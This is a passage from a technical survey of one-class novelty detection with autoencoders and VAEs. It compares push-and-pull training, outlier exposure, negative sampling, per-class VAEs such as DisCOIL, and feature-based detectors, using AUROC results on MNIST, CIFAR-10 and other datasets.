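| Two stages with sparsity and masking | 0.929 | 0.815 |

The full method improves the AUROC by 0.063, of which 0.027 comes from the larger code alone. With one stage, push-and-pull adds only 0.004, which is within the variation between random seeds. It becomes useful in the second stage, because ordinary training only trains that stage to copy its input, which has no effect on the result.

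The benefit depends on which digits are known. The second stage raised the AUROC from 0.722 to 0.816 when the known digits were 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they were 1, 2, 5, 7 and 8, the AUROC rose only from 0.921 to 0.922, probably because the 1s were no longer unseen. The sparsity penalty, which helped with 4, 5 and 7, lowered the AUROC from 0.816 to 0.782 in the first case. An engineer with only known-class data could not tell in advance whether to use the penalty.

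Even when it combined the image error with the change in the code, the detector missed 87 percent of the 9s and 40 percent of the 1s at a false rejection rate of about 5 percent. The full method's F1 score is also still no better than that of rejecting every image.

When only one digit is known, the second stage has almost no effect on MNIST, where the average AUROC is 0.994 with or without it. With 4 as the known digit, the AUROC is 0.990. This figure is an average over all nine unseen digits, so it does not measure how many 9s the detector accepts.

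### How much comes from the constraint

The table collects the average AUROCs from the one-versus-rest tests:

| Method | Built on | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE baseline | VAE | 0.970 | 0.583 |
| Memory | Autoencoder | 0.952 | 0.585 |
| Memory with adversarial training | Generative adversarial network | 0.965 | 0.653 |
| Latent density, Abati and colleagues | Autoencoder | 0.975 | 0.641 |
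| OCGAN | Denoising autoencoder | 0.975 | 0.657 |
| Compact codes, feature angle | Autoencoder | 0.975 | 0.741 |
| Yamaç and colleagues' plain autoencoder | Autoencoder | 0.947 | 0.690 |
| Push-and-pull, two stages | Autoencoder | 0.994 | 0.717 |

A plain autoencoder achieves about four fifths of push-and-pull's lead over the VAE on CIFAR-10. Yamaç and colleagues' version, which has the same first-stage network but no push-and-pull training, reaches 69.0 percent. Perera and colleagues list a denoising autoencoder at only 53.6 percent, so unconstrained autoencoders can differ from each other by more than any of these constraints adds.

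Model selection may account for some of the rest. Yamaç and colleagues chose both the margin and the stopping point using a validation set that includes unseen classes. They checked the model every 20 steps, which gives 100 candidates in the 2,000-step first stage and 300 in the 6,000-step second stage. The second stage therefore had more chances to find a favourable version, and on CIFAR-10 it added only 0.4 percentage points. The improvement appeared in all ten classes, though, so random variation alone probably doesn't explain it. Perera and colleagues chose their OCGAN models by reconstruction error on held-out known-class images, which an engineer could also do.

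Constraints can also make the known class harder to reconstruct. In Yamaç and colleagues' tests on damaged photographs, the plain autoencoder reconstructed sharp video frames at 63.0 dB and the two-stage model at 43.1 dB, about 100 times the squared error. The two-stage model still raised the average AUROC over 16 kinds of damage from 0.504 to 0.941. It also detected rain and underwater haze, which were not among its training alterations, although the clean photographs in the rain and haze tests came from a different collection, which may have made those tests easier. For the mildest blur, the AUROC fell from 0.727 to 0.600, perhaps because the larger error on clean frames hid the small difference made by the blur.

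The adversarial methods are difficult to train. OCGAN's search for bad codes can start only once the decoder produces reasonable images, and Perera and colleagues kept the codes it found away from the discriminators because those codes would hinder training. For MNIST, the compact-code detector needed a weight of 0.001 instead of 1 on its code-recovery term because the decoder had learned to produce extreme versions of the known digit. Push-and-pull avoids adversarial training, but its developers had to choose alterations for each dataset.

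Of these methods, only priors with several peaks were tested on VAEs, and those tests compared likelihoods between datasets. Yamaç and colleagues used VAEs only as baselines. A VAE could use the push-and-pull loss alongside its ELBO. However, the KL term and the random codes already blur its reconstructions, and the push might blur them further. A fair test would train the same VAE with and without the push, use held-out known-class images to decide when to stop training each one, and report the AUROC for each unseen class.

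## Training against other classes, real or generated

Push-and-pull training has to make its negatives, the training examples that the model should score as novel, by altering images of the known class. An engineer who also has images of other classes can use those as negatives. For example, a detector of 4s could train against other digits, letters or photographs from the internet, with a loss that penalises reconstructing them accurately. However, the detector may learn to reject little besides these negatives.

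### Raising the error on negatives

The simplest method trains the network to lower reconstruction error on wanted inputs and raise it on unwanted ones. Munawar, Vinayavekhin and De Magistris (2017) did this in *Limiting the Reconstruction Capability of Generative Neural Network using Negative Learning*. They tested it on MNIST digits and a real obstacle-detection problem, and report a significant improvement.

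If the loss is just the error on 4s minus the error on negatives, raising a 9's error from 400 to 401 is worth as much as lowering a 4's from 11 to 10. The 9 was already easy to reject, so this wastes effort that could go into reconstructing 4s. *Autoencoding Binary Classifiers for Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) avoids the problem by turning the autoencoder into a probabilistic classifier. If $S(x)$ is the reconstruction error, $e^{-S(x)}$ serves as the probability that $x$ belongs to the known class, and the loss is

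$$
\ell(x) = \begin{cases} S(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is from the known class,} \\ -\log\big(1 - e^{-S(x)}\big) & \text{if } x \text{ is a negative.} \end{cases}
$$

The penalty is 2.35 for a negative with an error of 0.1 but only 0.05 for one with an error of 3, so negatives that the model already reconstructs badly hardly affect training. If ordinary 4s have errors of about 10, the penalty for a 9 with the same error is less than 0.0001, which is too small to have any real effect. The engineer would have to rescale the error first.

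The paper reports better detection than earlier methods for both known and unknown anomalies. Its loss seems to be a natural way for reconstruction methods to use known anomalies, although Liznerski and colleagues wrote a year later that these methods have none. *Novel Applications for VAE-based Anomaly Detection Systems* (2022) applies the same penalty to VAEs to stop them generating unwanted data. *Reconstruction Error-based Anomaly Detection with Few Outlying Examples* (2023) uses a small number of labelled anomalies to widen the gap in reconstruction error between normal and anomalous data, and also reports better detection of unknown anomalies.

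### Outlier exposure

The methods above assume that someone has collected real anomalies. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used any large, varied dataset that does not overlap with the test data. Their loss adds a second term to whatever the model was already minimising:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[\ell(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\ell_{\text{OE}}(x')\big]$$

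For models that compute likelihoods, the second term compares an outlier $x'$ with a known image $x$:

$$\max\big\{0,\ D - \log p(x) + \log p(x')\big\},$$

where $D$ is the number of pixels. The loss is zero once the outlier's negative log-likelihood is at least one nat per pixel higher than the known image's. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, the required gap is 1,024 nats. If the known image scores 6,000, an outlier at 5,000 costs 2,024 and one at 7,100 costs nothing.

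They trained PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, on CIFAR-10. They then fine-tuned it for two epochs with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web images, after removing all CIFAR images from the collection. The last two columns give the share of known images that the model wrongly rejects when the threshold is low enough to catch 95 percent of the unseen ones.

| Unseen images | AUROC before | AUROC after | False rejections before | False rejections after |
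|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.158 | 0.758 | 98.8% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.524 | 0.685 | 96.1% | 89.8% |
| Textures | 0.694 | 0.888 | 96.8% | 48.9% |
| LSUN scenes | 0.764 | 0.909 | 76.9% | 43.2% |
| Average of eight sets | 0.658 | 0.837 | 66.6% | 46.4% |

Training against ordinary photographs as outliers corrected the reversed ranking of house numbers, which look nothing like most of those photographs. But the detector would still have to reject 87 percent of valid photographs to catch 95 percent of the house numbers. A VAE could use the same loss with its negative ELBO in place of the negative log-likelihood. The encoder could then satisfy the loss just by giving outliers bad codes, which would still help detection if the score includes the resulting error.

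Hendrycks and colleagues compared choices of outliers mainly with classifiers trained on several known classes. The variety of outliers mattered more than their number. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the average area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.785 with outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes to 0.851 with 30 classes and 0.853 with 50. Using only 50,000 of the 80 million pictures made almost no difference. Known images with added noise were poor outliers because the network memorised the noise pattern and did not get better at detecting anything else.

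*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) compared three methods in one-versus-rest tests with outliers. Deep SVDD trains on the known class alone and maps it close to a fixed point. The hypersphere classifier also maps the known class close to a fixed point, but pushes outliers away from it, using the loss $\ell(x)$ above with the squared distance as $S$. The third is an ordinary two-class classifier that separates the known class from the outliers.

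| Known class from | Deep SVDD, no outliers | Hypersphere classifier | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.648 | 0.959 | 0.961 |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 0.611 | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| Bird species | 0.590 | 0.832 | 0.841 |
| Textures | 0.568 | 0.727 | 0.733 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.863 | 0.873 | 0.864 |
| MNIST | 0.976 | 0.982 | 0.984 |

On CIFAR-10, training with outliers raised the AUROC by about 0.31, far more than any of the constraints on autoencoders did. The best possible score, $\log p_{\text{unseen}}(x) - \log p_{\text{known}}(x)$, helps explain why an ordinary classifier succeeds. A classifier trained on equal numbers of known images and outliers estimates this difference, with the outliers' density in place of the unseen classes'. This works well when the two densities are similar, as they are for random photographs and CIFAR-10's other nine classes.

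Training against outliers works badly if they differ from the anomalies to be detected. Random photographs hardly helped to find manufacturing defects such as damaged screws. With them, the hypersphere classifier had an AUROC of about 0.70 and the ordinary classifier 0.66, while the best method for that dataset reaches about 0.99 without them. On MNIST, the outliers were handwritten letters, and there was little room left to improve.

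On ImageNet, the ordinary classifier trained with only about 256 random outliers had a better AUROC than the best earlier method. Liznerski and colleagues also used an evolutionary search to find the best and worst single outlier for each known class. On CIFAR-10, the hypersphere classifier's AUROC averaged 0.777 with the best outlier and 0.433 with the worst, which is below chance, so one badly chosen outlier can reverse the ranking. The worst outliers were often similar in colour to the known class.

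### Negative sampling in a VAE

Csiszárik, Benkő and Varga (2019), in *Negative Sampling in Variational Autoencoders*, designed a loss specifically for VAEs. It leaves the decoder alone and tells the encoder where to put the negatives. Known images still have codes near the usual prior $p(z)$, a standard Gaussian. Negatives have a prior of their own, $\bar p(z)$, which is the same Gaussian with its centre moved. For a known image $x$ and a negative $\bar x$, the loss is

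$$-\text{ELBO}(x) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid \bar x)\,\Vert\,\bar p(z)\big).$$

For small grey images, the code had 10 entries and the negative prior had a mean of 8 in each. A negative whose encoding matches that prior exactly therefore has an ordinary KL term of $\tfrac12 \times 10 \times 8^2 = 320$ nats. In one set of runs, the KL term averaged about 16 for the known clothing and over 320 for unseen digits.

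The decoder never trains on codes near the negative prior, so it should also reconstruct negatives badly. But the method doesn't depend on this. When Csiszárik and colleagues trained the decoder to reconstruct the negatives as well, it reproduced even the unseen digits, yet the AUROC was still 0.99 using the likelihood and 1.00 using the KL term. An engineer who trains this way and then rejects by squared error alone could lose the benefit of training with negatives.

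The experiments used digits, clothing and letters as known data, unseen data and negatives, in every combination. Others used negatives generated by the model itself. The table gives AUROCs for VAEs with a Bernoulli decoder.

| Known | Unseen | Real negatives | Score | No negatives | Real | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Digits | Letters | Likelihood | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
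| Clothing | Digits | Letters | KL term | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Digits | Letters | Clothing | KL term | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Letters | Clothing | Digits | KL term | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Letters | Digits | Clothing | KL term | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Other photographs | KL term | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Letters work very well as negatives for a clothing model tested on digits, because letters and digits look alike. Training a letter model against clothing does little to help it reject digits. In the fourth row, training the letter model against digits even made it worse at rejecting clothing.

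The result in the first row also depends on the decoder. With a Gaussian decoder and no negatives, the likelihood separated clothing from digits with an AUROC of 0.98, and adding generated negatives reduced the AUROC to 0.80. Changing the decoder did not help with CIFAR-10 and house numbers, where the likelihood's AUROC was 0.25 with the Gaussian decoder and no negatives.

The team chose how far to move the negative prior by testing on clothing against digits and on CIFAR-10 against house numbers. The results for those two pairs therefore benefited somewhat from tuning on the unseen classes.

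### Generated negatives

Generated negatives do not require another dataset. For the last column of the table, the VAE's own decoder generates them during training. The encoder learns to place these images $\hat x$ near the negative prior, while the decoder is also trained to minimize $\mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid \hat x)\,\Vert\,p(z))$, so that the encoder places them near the ordinary prior. As the two networks compete, the generated images should come to resemble the known class more closely, making them harder negatives than noise. With random noise as the negatives, the likelihood's AUROC for clothing against digits was 0.47, no better than without negatives.

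Training against the decoder's images improved the KL score in every combination of the three grey datasets. It also worsened the fit to the known class, whose average score in the clothing test rose from 0.44 to 0.68 bits per dimension. Training against a perfect decoder's images would make no sense, because they would be indistinguishable from real ones. Csiszárik and colleagues reply that decoders are never perfect and that the images may help earlier in training, and the improved KL scores support them.

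A separate network can also do the judging. Guo, Gichoya and colleagues (2021), in *CVAD*, first train a VAE with two encoders and two decoders, one pair for the overall image and one for finer detail. They then train a discriminator to distinguish the original images from the VAE's reconstructions, using the usual cross-entropy loss for two classes. The novelty score combines both parts:

$$S(x) = \tfrac12\left(\frac{\ell(x) - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}} + S_D(x)\right)$$

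Here $\ell$ is the VAE's loss, which they call its reconstruction error, and $S_D$ is the discriminator's probability that the image is novel. They take the minimum and maximum over the whole dataset. A deployed detector would need fixed values, because otherwise one extreme input would shrink the first term for all the others.

| Known class | Unseen images | VAE part | Discriminator | Combined |
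|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal chest X-rays | Abnormal chest X-rays | 0.602 | 0.672 | 0.696 |
| Normal chest X-rays | Skin photographs | 0.517 | 0.809 | 0.803 |
| Benign skin lesions | Malignant lesions | 0.746 | 0.724 | 0.749 |
| Benign skin lesions | Birds | 0.995 | 0.874 | 0.983 |
| Benign skin lesions | X-rays of vein filters | 0.995 | 0.055 | 0.978 |

In the last row, the discriminator on its own ranked the X-rays as more normal than real skin photographs in about 95 percent of pairs, probably because its negatives were all reconstructions of skin photographs. It could distinguish these from the originals by blur and other traces of the decoder, which an X-ray doesn't have. Guo and colleagues get a good combined result only because the VAE reconstructs these X-rays very badly. On the chest X-rays, where the VAE is weak, most of the detection performance comes from the discriminator.

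### Atypical members of the known class

Schlachter, Liao and Yang (2019), in *Deep One-Class Classification Using Intra-Class Splitting*, take their negatives from the known class itself. They train an autoencoder on all the known images and measure how closely each reconstruction matches its original. They label the worst-matched 10 percent "atypical" and use them as negatives for a second network. This network is an ordinary image classifier with an extra part that learns a distance between 0 and 1 for pairs of codes.

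The second network trains on three losses in turn:

- A closeness loss, $-\log(1 - \operatorname{dist}(z_i, z_j))$, brings the codes of typical images together.
- A two-class cross-entropy loss separates typical images from atypical ones.
- A dispersion loss, $-\log \operatorname{dist}(z_i, z_j)$, spreads the atypical images apart, so that they should surround the typical ones on all sides.

On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC over the ten classes is 0.693, compared with 0.564 for the similarity measure that made the split and 0.648 for Deep SVDD. The split alone, without the closeness and dispersion losses, gives 0.625. On MNIST the averages are 0.942 for the full method and 0.948 for Deep SVDD. (The paper claims a 1.4 percent improvement over Deep SVDD on MNIST, which its own table does not support.)

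When 4 is the known digit, the AUROC is only 0.865, compared with 0.949 for Deep SVDD. Schlachter and colleagues blame the fixed share of 10 percent, which they had not tuned for each class. The negatives selected with the autoencoder may also have been poor, since its similarity measure had an AUROC of only 0.766 for 4s.

This method also trains the network to reject real 4s. A threshold set on held-out 4s still limits how many the network rejects, but those it does reject will tend to be in unusual styles.

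### Unseen classes unlike the negatives

Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, tested whether training a detector to reject one class helps it reject others. They trained a detector on one known class and one class of negatives, then measured how many inputs from each remaining class it rejected at a fixed false rejection rate. They compared these results with those of a similar detector trained without negatives. Their six models included an ordinary autoencoder and two versions of it that use negatives, one of them the autoencoding binary classifier.

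When the negatives resembled the known class, training against them made the detector much better at catching some classes and much worse at catching others. With T-shirts and tops as the known class and shirts as negatives, it caught many more pullovers, which look like shirts, but performed the same or much worse on classes unlike shirts, such as boots. The effect was stronger on recordings of radio signals. Training against one kind of misuse raised the share caught from almost zero to over 93 percent for that kind and a similar one, but lowered it by more than 50 percentage points for two dissimilar kinds.

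Negatives unlike the known class were safer. With sneakers as the negatives, the detector caught at least 80 percent of sneakers, sandals, boots and bags, and its results on other clothing stayed about the same. Using both shirts and sneakers improved detection of most classes but still worsened it for trousers, which resemble neither. Ye and colleagues report similar trends across all six models and three datasets.

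*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) gives an example with coloured digits. A classifier trained only on blue anomalies learned to flag blue and did not handle a cyan 5 or a yellow 8 properly. A detector of 4s trained against 9s might similarly learn to reject any digit with a closed loop at the top. It would then reject closed 4s and accept 1s.

The success of random photographs on CIFAR-10 is consistent with these results, because those negatives covered thousands of kinds of object and most unseen classes resembled some of them. An engineer with several classes of negatives can test whether the detector rejects unseen classes by leaving one class out of training, measuring how many of its members the detector rejects, and repeating this for each class. The result for the worst class is the most useful, because future inputs may resemble the negatives even less.

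### One VAE per class

When several known classes each have their own VAE, every class can supply negatives for the others. The system can also classify images by running each one through every VAE and choosing the class whose VAE gives the lowest error. If all the errors are high, it rejects the image. Adding a class requires training one more VAE and leaves the others unchanged.

Rejection becomes harder as the number of classes grows. Suppose ten digit models each have a threshold that accepts 95 percent of their own class. The system accepts a 4 if any model does, so it still rejects at most 5 percent of 4s. But a shoe also has ten chances to get in. If each model accepts 5 percent of shoes, independently of the others, at least one of them accepts

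$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

of shoes. Real models would make overlapping mistakes, which lowers this figure.

Rezaeifar, Taran and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Classification by Re-generation*, built such a system with a different rejection rule. They pass each image through every VAE 300 times. Because the codes are random, each model produces a distribution of 300 errors instead of a single number. If $P_1$ is the distribution with the lowest errors and $P_2$ the next lowest, the system rejects the image when

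$$\mathrm{KL}(P_1 \,\Vert\, P_2) < t.$$

With 15-number codes, the system classified 98.27 percent of MNIST digits correctly without rejection. At a threshold of 10, accuracy on the accepted digits rose to 99.73 percent, but the system rejected 4.8 percent of all digits despite classifying them correctly. When tested on images of clothing, it rejected 92.65 percent at this threshold and 97.76 percent at a threshold of 30. At the higher threshold, it also rejected 10.9 percent of all digits despite classifying them correctly.

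The rule detects ambiguity more directly than novelty. For two Gaussian distributions with the same spread $\sigma$ and means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the divergence is $(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 / (2\sigma^2)$. With a spread of 2, if the two best models reconstruct an image of a 4 with average errors of 100 and 110, the divergence is 12.5. If they reconstruct an image of a shoe with average errors of 400 and 420, it is 50, so the system accepts the shoe more confidently than it accepts the 4. Most clothing images evidently did not behave like this, but a rule that also checks whether the lowest error is normal for its class would be safer. Rezaeifar and colleagues did not test the system on an unseen digit.

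### When the errors are not comparable

Choosing the class with the lowest error works only if the models' errors are on a common scale. Suppose the class-1 VAE's errors on class-1 images average 5, with a spread of 1, and the class-2 VAE's errors on class-2 images average 2, with a spread of 0.5. If a new class-1 image scores 5 under the first model and 4 under the second, the system assigns it to class 2, even though 5 is the average error for class 1 and 4 is four spreads above the average for class 2.

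Both models have good discriminability here, meaning that each separates its own class from the other. A threshold of 3 on the second model would reject the image. But the two models' errors are not comparable. This is likely whenever some classes are harder to reconstruct than others. For example, an 8 has more strokes to get wrong than a 1, so the model of 1s may reconstruct simple images of other digits with less error than the correct model does.

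One remedy is to subtract each model's average error and divide by its spread, both measured on held-out images of its own class. The image then scores (5 − 5)/1 = 0 under the first model and (4 − 2)/0.5 = 4 under the second, and the system classifies it correctly. Another is to compare likelihoods instead of squared errors. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule assigns an image to the class under which it is most likely, so exact likelihoods can be compared directly across models. But a VAE gives only a lower bound on the likelihood, and the gap between the bound and the true value can differ between models.

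### DisCOIL

Sun, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Exemplar-free Class Incremental Learning via Discriminative and Comparable One-class Classifiers*, train one-class classifiers so that their outputs can be compared. Their system, DisCOIL, learns classes in batches, such as two digits at a time, and is not allowed to keep any images from earlier batches. An ordinary classifier forgets the old classes under these conditions. DisCOIL avoids this by training one VAE per class and then freezing it, so that training on later classes doesn't change it.

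Let $s_i(x)$ be the squared error of image $x$ under the VAE for class $i$. Two hinge losses, which are zero once a condition holds, keep these errors in fixed ranges:

$$L_{\text{intra}} = \operatorname{mean}_{x \in \text{class } i}\ \max\{0,\ s_i(x) - r_{\text{intra}}\}$$

$$L_{\text{inter}} = \operatorname{mean}_{x' \notin \text{class } i}\ \max\{0,\ r_{\text{inter}} - s_i(x')\}$$

The first pushes errors on the VAE's own class below an upper bound $r_{\text{intra}}$. The second pushes errors on negatives above a larger bound $r_{\text{inter}}$. All the VAEs share the same two bounds. If the bounds are 1 and 3, the costs are as follows:

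| Training image | Error | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Own class | 0.8 | 0 |
| Own class | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Negative | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Negative | 3.5 | 0 |

Ordinary training would keep adjusting the network to reduce the error of 0.8, which makes the network more likely to memorise its training images. With the hinge, training concentrates on images that the VAE still reconstructs badly.

Some of the negatives are real images of the other classes in the current batch. The rest are pseudo-samples of earlier classes, which DisCOIL generates by drawing random codes from the prior and passing them through the frozen decoders. It uses pseudo-samples because it may not store images of those earlier classes.

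A third loss compares the new VAE with the earlier ones on images of the new class:

$$L_{\text{CC}} = \operatorname{mean}_{x \in \text{class } i}\ \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j<i} \max\{0,\ s_i(x) - s_j(x)\}$$

If the new VAE has an error of 1.6 on an image and an earlier one has 1.2, that pair contributes 0.4 before averaging. This matters because the earlier VAEs never see the new class and may happen to reconstruct it well. The only way to correct this is to make the new VAE reconstruct it even better. The total loss is

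$$L = L_{\text{intra}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{CC}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{inter}} + L_{\text{KL}},$$

where the last term is the VAE's usual KL term.

If training fully succeeds, an image from old class $j$ has $s_j < r_{\text{intra}}$ under its own VAE and $s_i > r_{\text{inter}}$ under the new one, so $s_j < s_i$ and the system chooses correctly. In the example, the two errors would be below 1 and above 3, respectively. But the second condition relies on pseudo-samples, and real images of an old class may not meet it if the decoder generates poor images of that class.

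### DisCOIL's results

Sun and colleagues measured accuracy after the system had learned all the classes. In some versions, the VAEs reconstruct features from a pretrained extractor instead of the image's pixels. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes. The table compares DisCOIL with a system that uses one Deep SVDD model per class and with OWM, which trains a single network and restricts its weight updates to preserve what it learned about earlier classes.

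| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with extractor | Tiny-ImageNet with extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Deep SVDD per class | 86.1% | 38.4% | 69.0% | 41.4% |
| OWM | 96.3% | 52.8% | 75.4% | 40.3% |
| DisCOIL | 96.7% | 44.5% | 77.4% | 50.8% |

On MNIST, DisCOIL comes within one percentage point of a network trained on all the digits at once, which reaches 97.7 percent. On CIFAR-10 without the extractor, it does worse than OWM. Sun and colleagues say that the VAEs could not generate good pseudo-samples of these photographs. With the extractor, DisCOIL leads OWM by 2 points. (The text of the paper claims a lead of 4.37 points over the second-best method, but the table shows 1.96.)

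They also removed parts of the loss, using CIFAR-10 with the extractor:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full DisCOIL | 77.35% |
| Without the comparison with earlier VAEs | 76.97% |
| Without pseudo-samples | 76.89% |
| Without any negatives | 75.74% |

The extractor adds 33 points, by far the largest gain. All the negatives together add 1.6 points. The pseudo-samples and the comparison with earlier VAEs each add only about half a point, which could be within the variation between runs. Errors may be comparable across classes largely because of the shared upper bound, which puts them in the same range without any negatives.

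These accuracies measure how well DisCOIL sorts images among classes it has trained on. Every test image belongs to one of those classes, and the system always picks one, so the accuracies don't measure how well it rejects unseen classes. The two bounds suggest a rejection rule: with bounds of 1 and 3, the system could reject any image whose lowest error is above 2. But training enforces the lower bound of 3 only on the negatives, so an unseen class could still have an error below 1 under one of the VAEs. A proper test would train on eight of the digits, set the threshold on held-out images of those eight, and measure how many images of the other two the system accepts.

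### Later work on learning classes one at a time

No direct successor to DisCOIL seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, and recent work on the same problem mostly stores something simpler than a VAE. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) describes a common strategy, which is to store one average feature vector per class. *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026) notes that several recent methods assign an image to the class with the nearest average. These methods measure all distances in one shared feature space, which avoids the mismatch between separately trained decoders, but images from a class that varies widely can still be farther from their average than images from a compact class.

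With a shared space, however, training the feature extractor on new classes moves the features of old classes, whose averages can't be recomputed because the old images are gone. Both papers try to compensate for this drift. DisCOIL avoids it by never changing a finished VAE, but it has to store a whole network for each class.

*Study of Class-Incremental Radio Frequency Fingerprint Recognition Without Storing Exemplars* (2026), which identifies radio transmitters, also uses pseudo-samples. It fits a mixture of Gaussians to each class's features and later draws artificial features from the mixtures to train a single classifier on old and new classes together. This avoids generating realistic raw inputs, which DisCOIL's VAEs could not do well for photographs. A single classifier also removes the need to compare separate models, but it provides no reconstruction error for rejecting unseen classes.

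## Choosing between a VAE and other one-class detectors

Most detectors that outperform a VAE on photographs compute features of the image and measure their distance from the features of the known class, instead of reconstructing the image. On one-class CIFAR-10, the plain VAE averages an AUROC of 0.583, while the best of these detectors exceed 0.9. On other kinds of data the difference is smaller, and sometimes reconstruction does better.

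### How the alternatives work

Deep SVDD trains an encoder $\phi$ without a decoder. It fixes a point $c$ and minimises the average of

$$\lVert \phi(x_i) - c \rVert^2$$

over the known images. The same distance is the novelty score. An encoder that outputs $c$ for every input would achieve a perfect loss and accept everything. Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-Class Classification*, call this "hypersphere collapse". Earlier teams avoided it by restricting the architecture or starting from a trained autoencoder.

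Sohn and colleagues split the work into two stages. They first train a feature extractor $f$ on the known class with a self-supervised task, meaning one that needs no labels. They then fit a simple detector to the features, such as a kernel density estimate (KDE):

$$S_{\text{KDE}}(x) = -\log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\gamma \lVert f(x) - f(x_i) \rVert^2}$$

The score is low when many known images have features close to those of $x$.

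Their best task is contrastive learning. The program makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. Training makes the features of the two copies similar and those of different images dissimilar. If $s^+$ is the similarity between the copies and $s_k$ the similarity to another image $k$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}.$$

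With $\tau = 0.5$, $s^+ = 0.9$ and one other image, the loss is 0.18 if that image's similarity is 0.1 and 0.60 if it is 0.8. In a one-class problem the other image is also a 4, so training pushes 4s apart. With large batches the features spread almost evenly over a sphere, so any unseen image has a known one nearby. Sohn and colleagues reduce this effect by using small batches. They also treat rotated copies as separate images, which leaves the unrotated ones a smaller part of the sphere.

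A pretrained extractor avoids this training. Xiao and colleagues used an existing network trained by contrastive learning on ImageNet. They grouped the known class's features into four clusters and scored each input by the Mahalanobis distance from its features to the nearest cluster centre.

A normalising flow can also estimate the likelihood of features instead of pixels. Kim and colleagues trained NICE, a simple flow, on embeddings, the lists of features that a pretrained network computes for its inputs.

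Diffusion models also use reconstruction, but they learn to remove noise from images of the known class. To score a test image, the detector adds noise to it, removes the noise with the model, and compares the result with the original. The noise limits how much of the image the model can copy, as the bottleneck does in a VAE. With too little noise, a model trained on 4s can still reproduce a 9, while too much makes it turn even a valid 4 into a different 4. Orglmeister and colleagues cite a diffusion detector by Graham and colleagues that combines several reconstruction errors. None of the studies compared below tested a diffusion detector on one-class CIFAR-10.

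### Results on one-class CIFAR-10

| Features | Images used to learn the features | Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | Known class | Distance to a fixed point | 0.648 |
| Denoising autoencoder | Known class | KDE | 0.835 |
| Rotation prediction | Known class | KDE | 0.913 |
| Contrastive, with rotated copies | Known class | One-class SVM | 0.925 |
| ImageNet classifier | ImageNet, with labels | Mahalanobis distance | 0.862 |
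| ImageNet contrastive | ImageNet, without labels | Mahalanobis distance | 0.938 |
| Embeddings | Pretrained network | Flow likelihood | 0.953 |

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the known data. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) lists an average of 0.648 for this method without learned features, the same as for Deep SVDD. A deep network does not help much if its training objective produces poor features. Unlike the VAE, however, Deep SVDD stays above 0.5 on all ten classes.

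The small differences at the top of the table mean little because the protocols differ. Sohn and colleagues trained on the 5,000 training images of one class and tested against all nine other classes, averaging five runs. Xiao and colleagues also averaged five runs, but tested against an equal number of randomly chosen images from the other classes. Kim and colleagues split the images as they had split their tabular data, using half of the known class for training. Their lead of 0.028 over contrastive features could come from the pretrained network, the data split or the flow.

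The pretrained features also draw on more information, because ImageNet contains many animals and vehicles similar to the CIFAR-10 classes treated as unseen. This advantage is legitimate, since an engineer with only truck photographs can still download such a network, but it may not carry over to unusual subjects. Among the methods in Xiao and colleagues' table that use only the known class, a contrastive method called CSI has the best result, 0.943. Contrastive training can take 1,000 or more passes through the data, and the engineer has to repeat it for every new known class.

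Choosing some of the settings also required examples of unseen classes. Sohn and colleagues measured AUROC on a validation set and found that batches of 32 images worked best. An engineer with data from only one class could not measure AUROC.

### Features and detectors

Changing the features usually matters more than changing the detector. Deep SVDD's average AUROC rises from 0.648 on CIFAR-10 pixels to 0.910 on the embeddings that Kim and colleagues used, and replacing it with the flow adds 0.042. *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025) kept the detector fixed and changed the pretrained network, in tests with only a few normal images. The AUROC ranged from 0.731 with WideResNet, an older convolutional network, to 0.961 with DINOv3, a recent self-supervised one.

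The choice of detector still affects performance. Sohn and colleagues used a network trained to recognise which way up an image is to compare two novelty scores. On CIFAR-10, the network's confidence that an image was upright gave an AUROC of 0.868, and a kernel density estimate (KDE) on its features gave 0.893. On photographs of manufactured products with defects, switching from confidence to the KDE raised the AUROC from 0.710 to 0.835.

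A badly matched detector can reverse the ranking of normal and anomalous inputs even when the features are excellent. *Spatial Autoregressive Modeling of DINOv3 Embeddings for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) compared several detectors that use DINO features on product photographs from the VisA dataset. A nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.99, while a mixture-model detector scored about 0.3.

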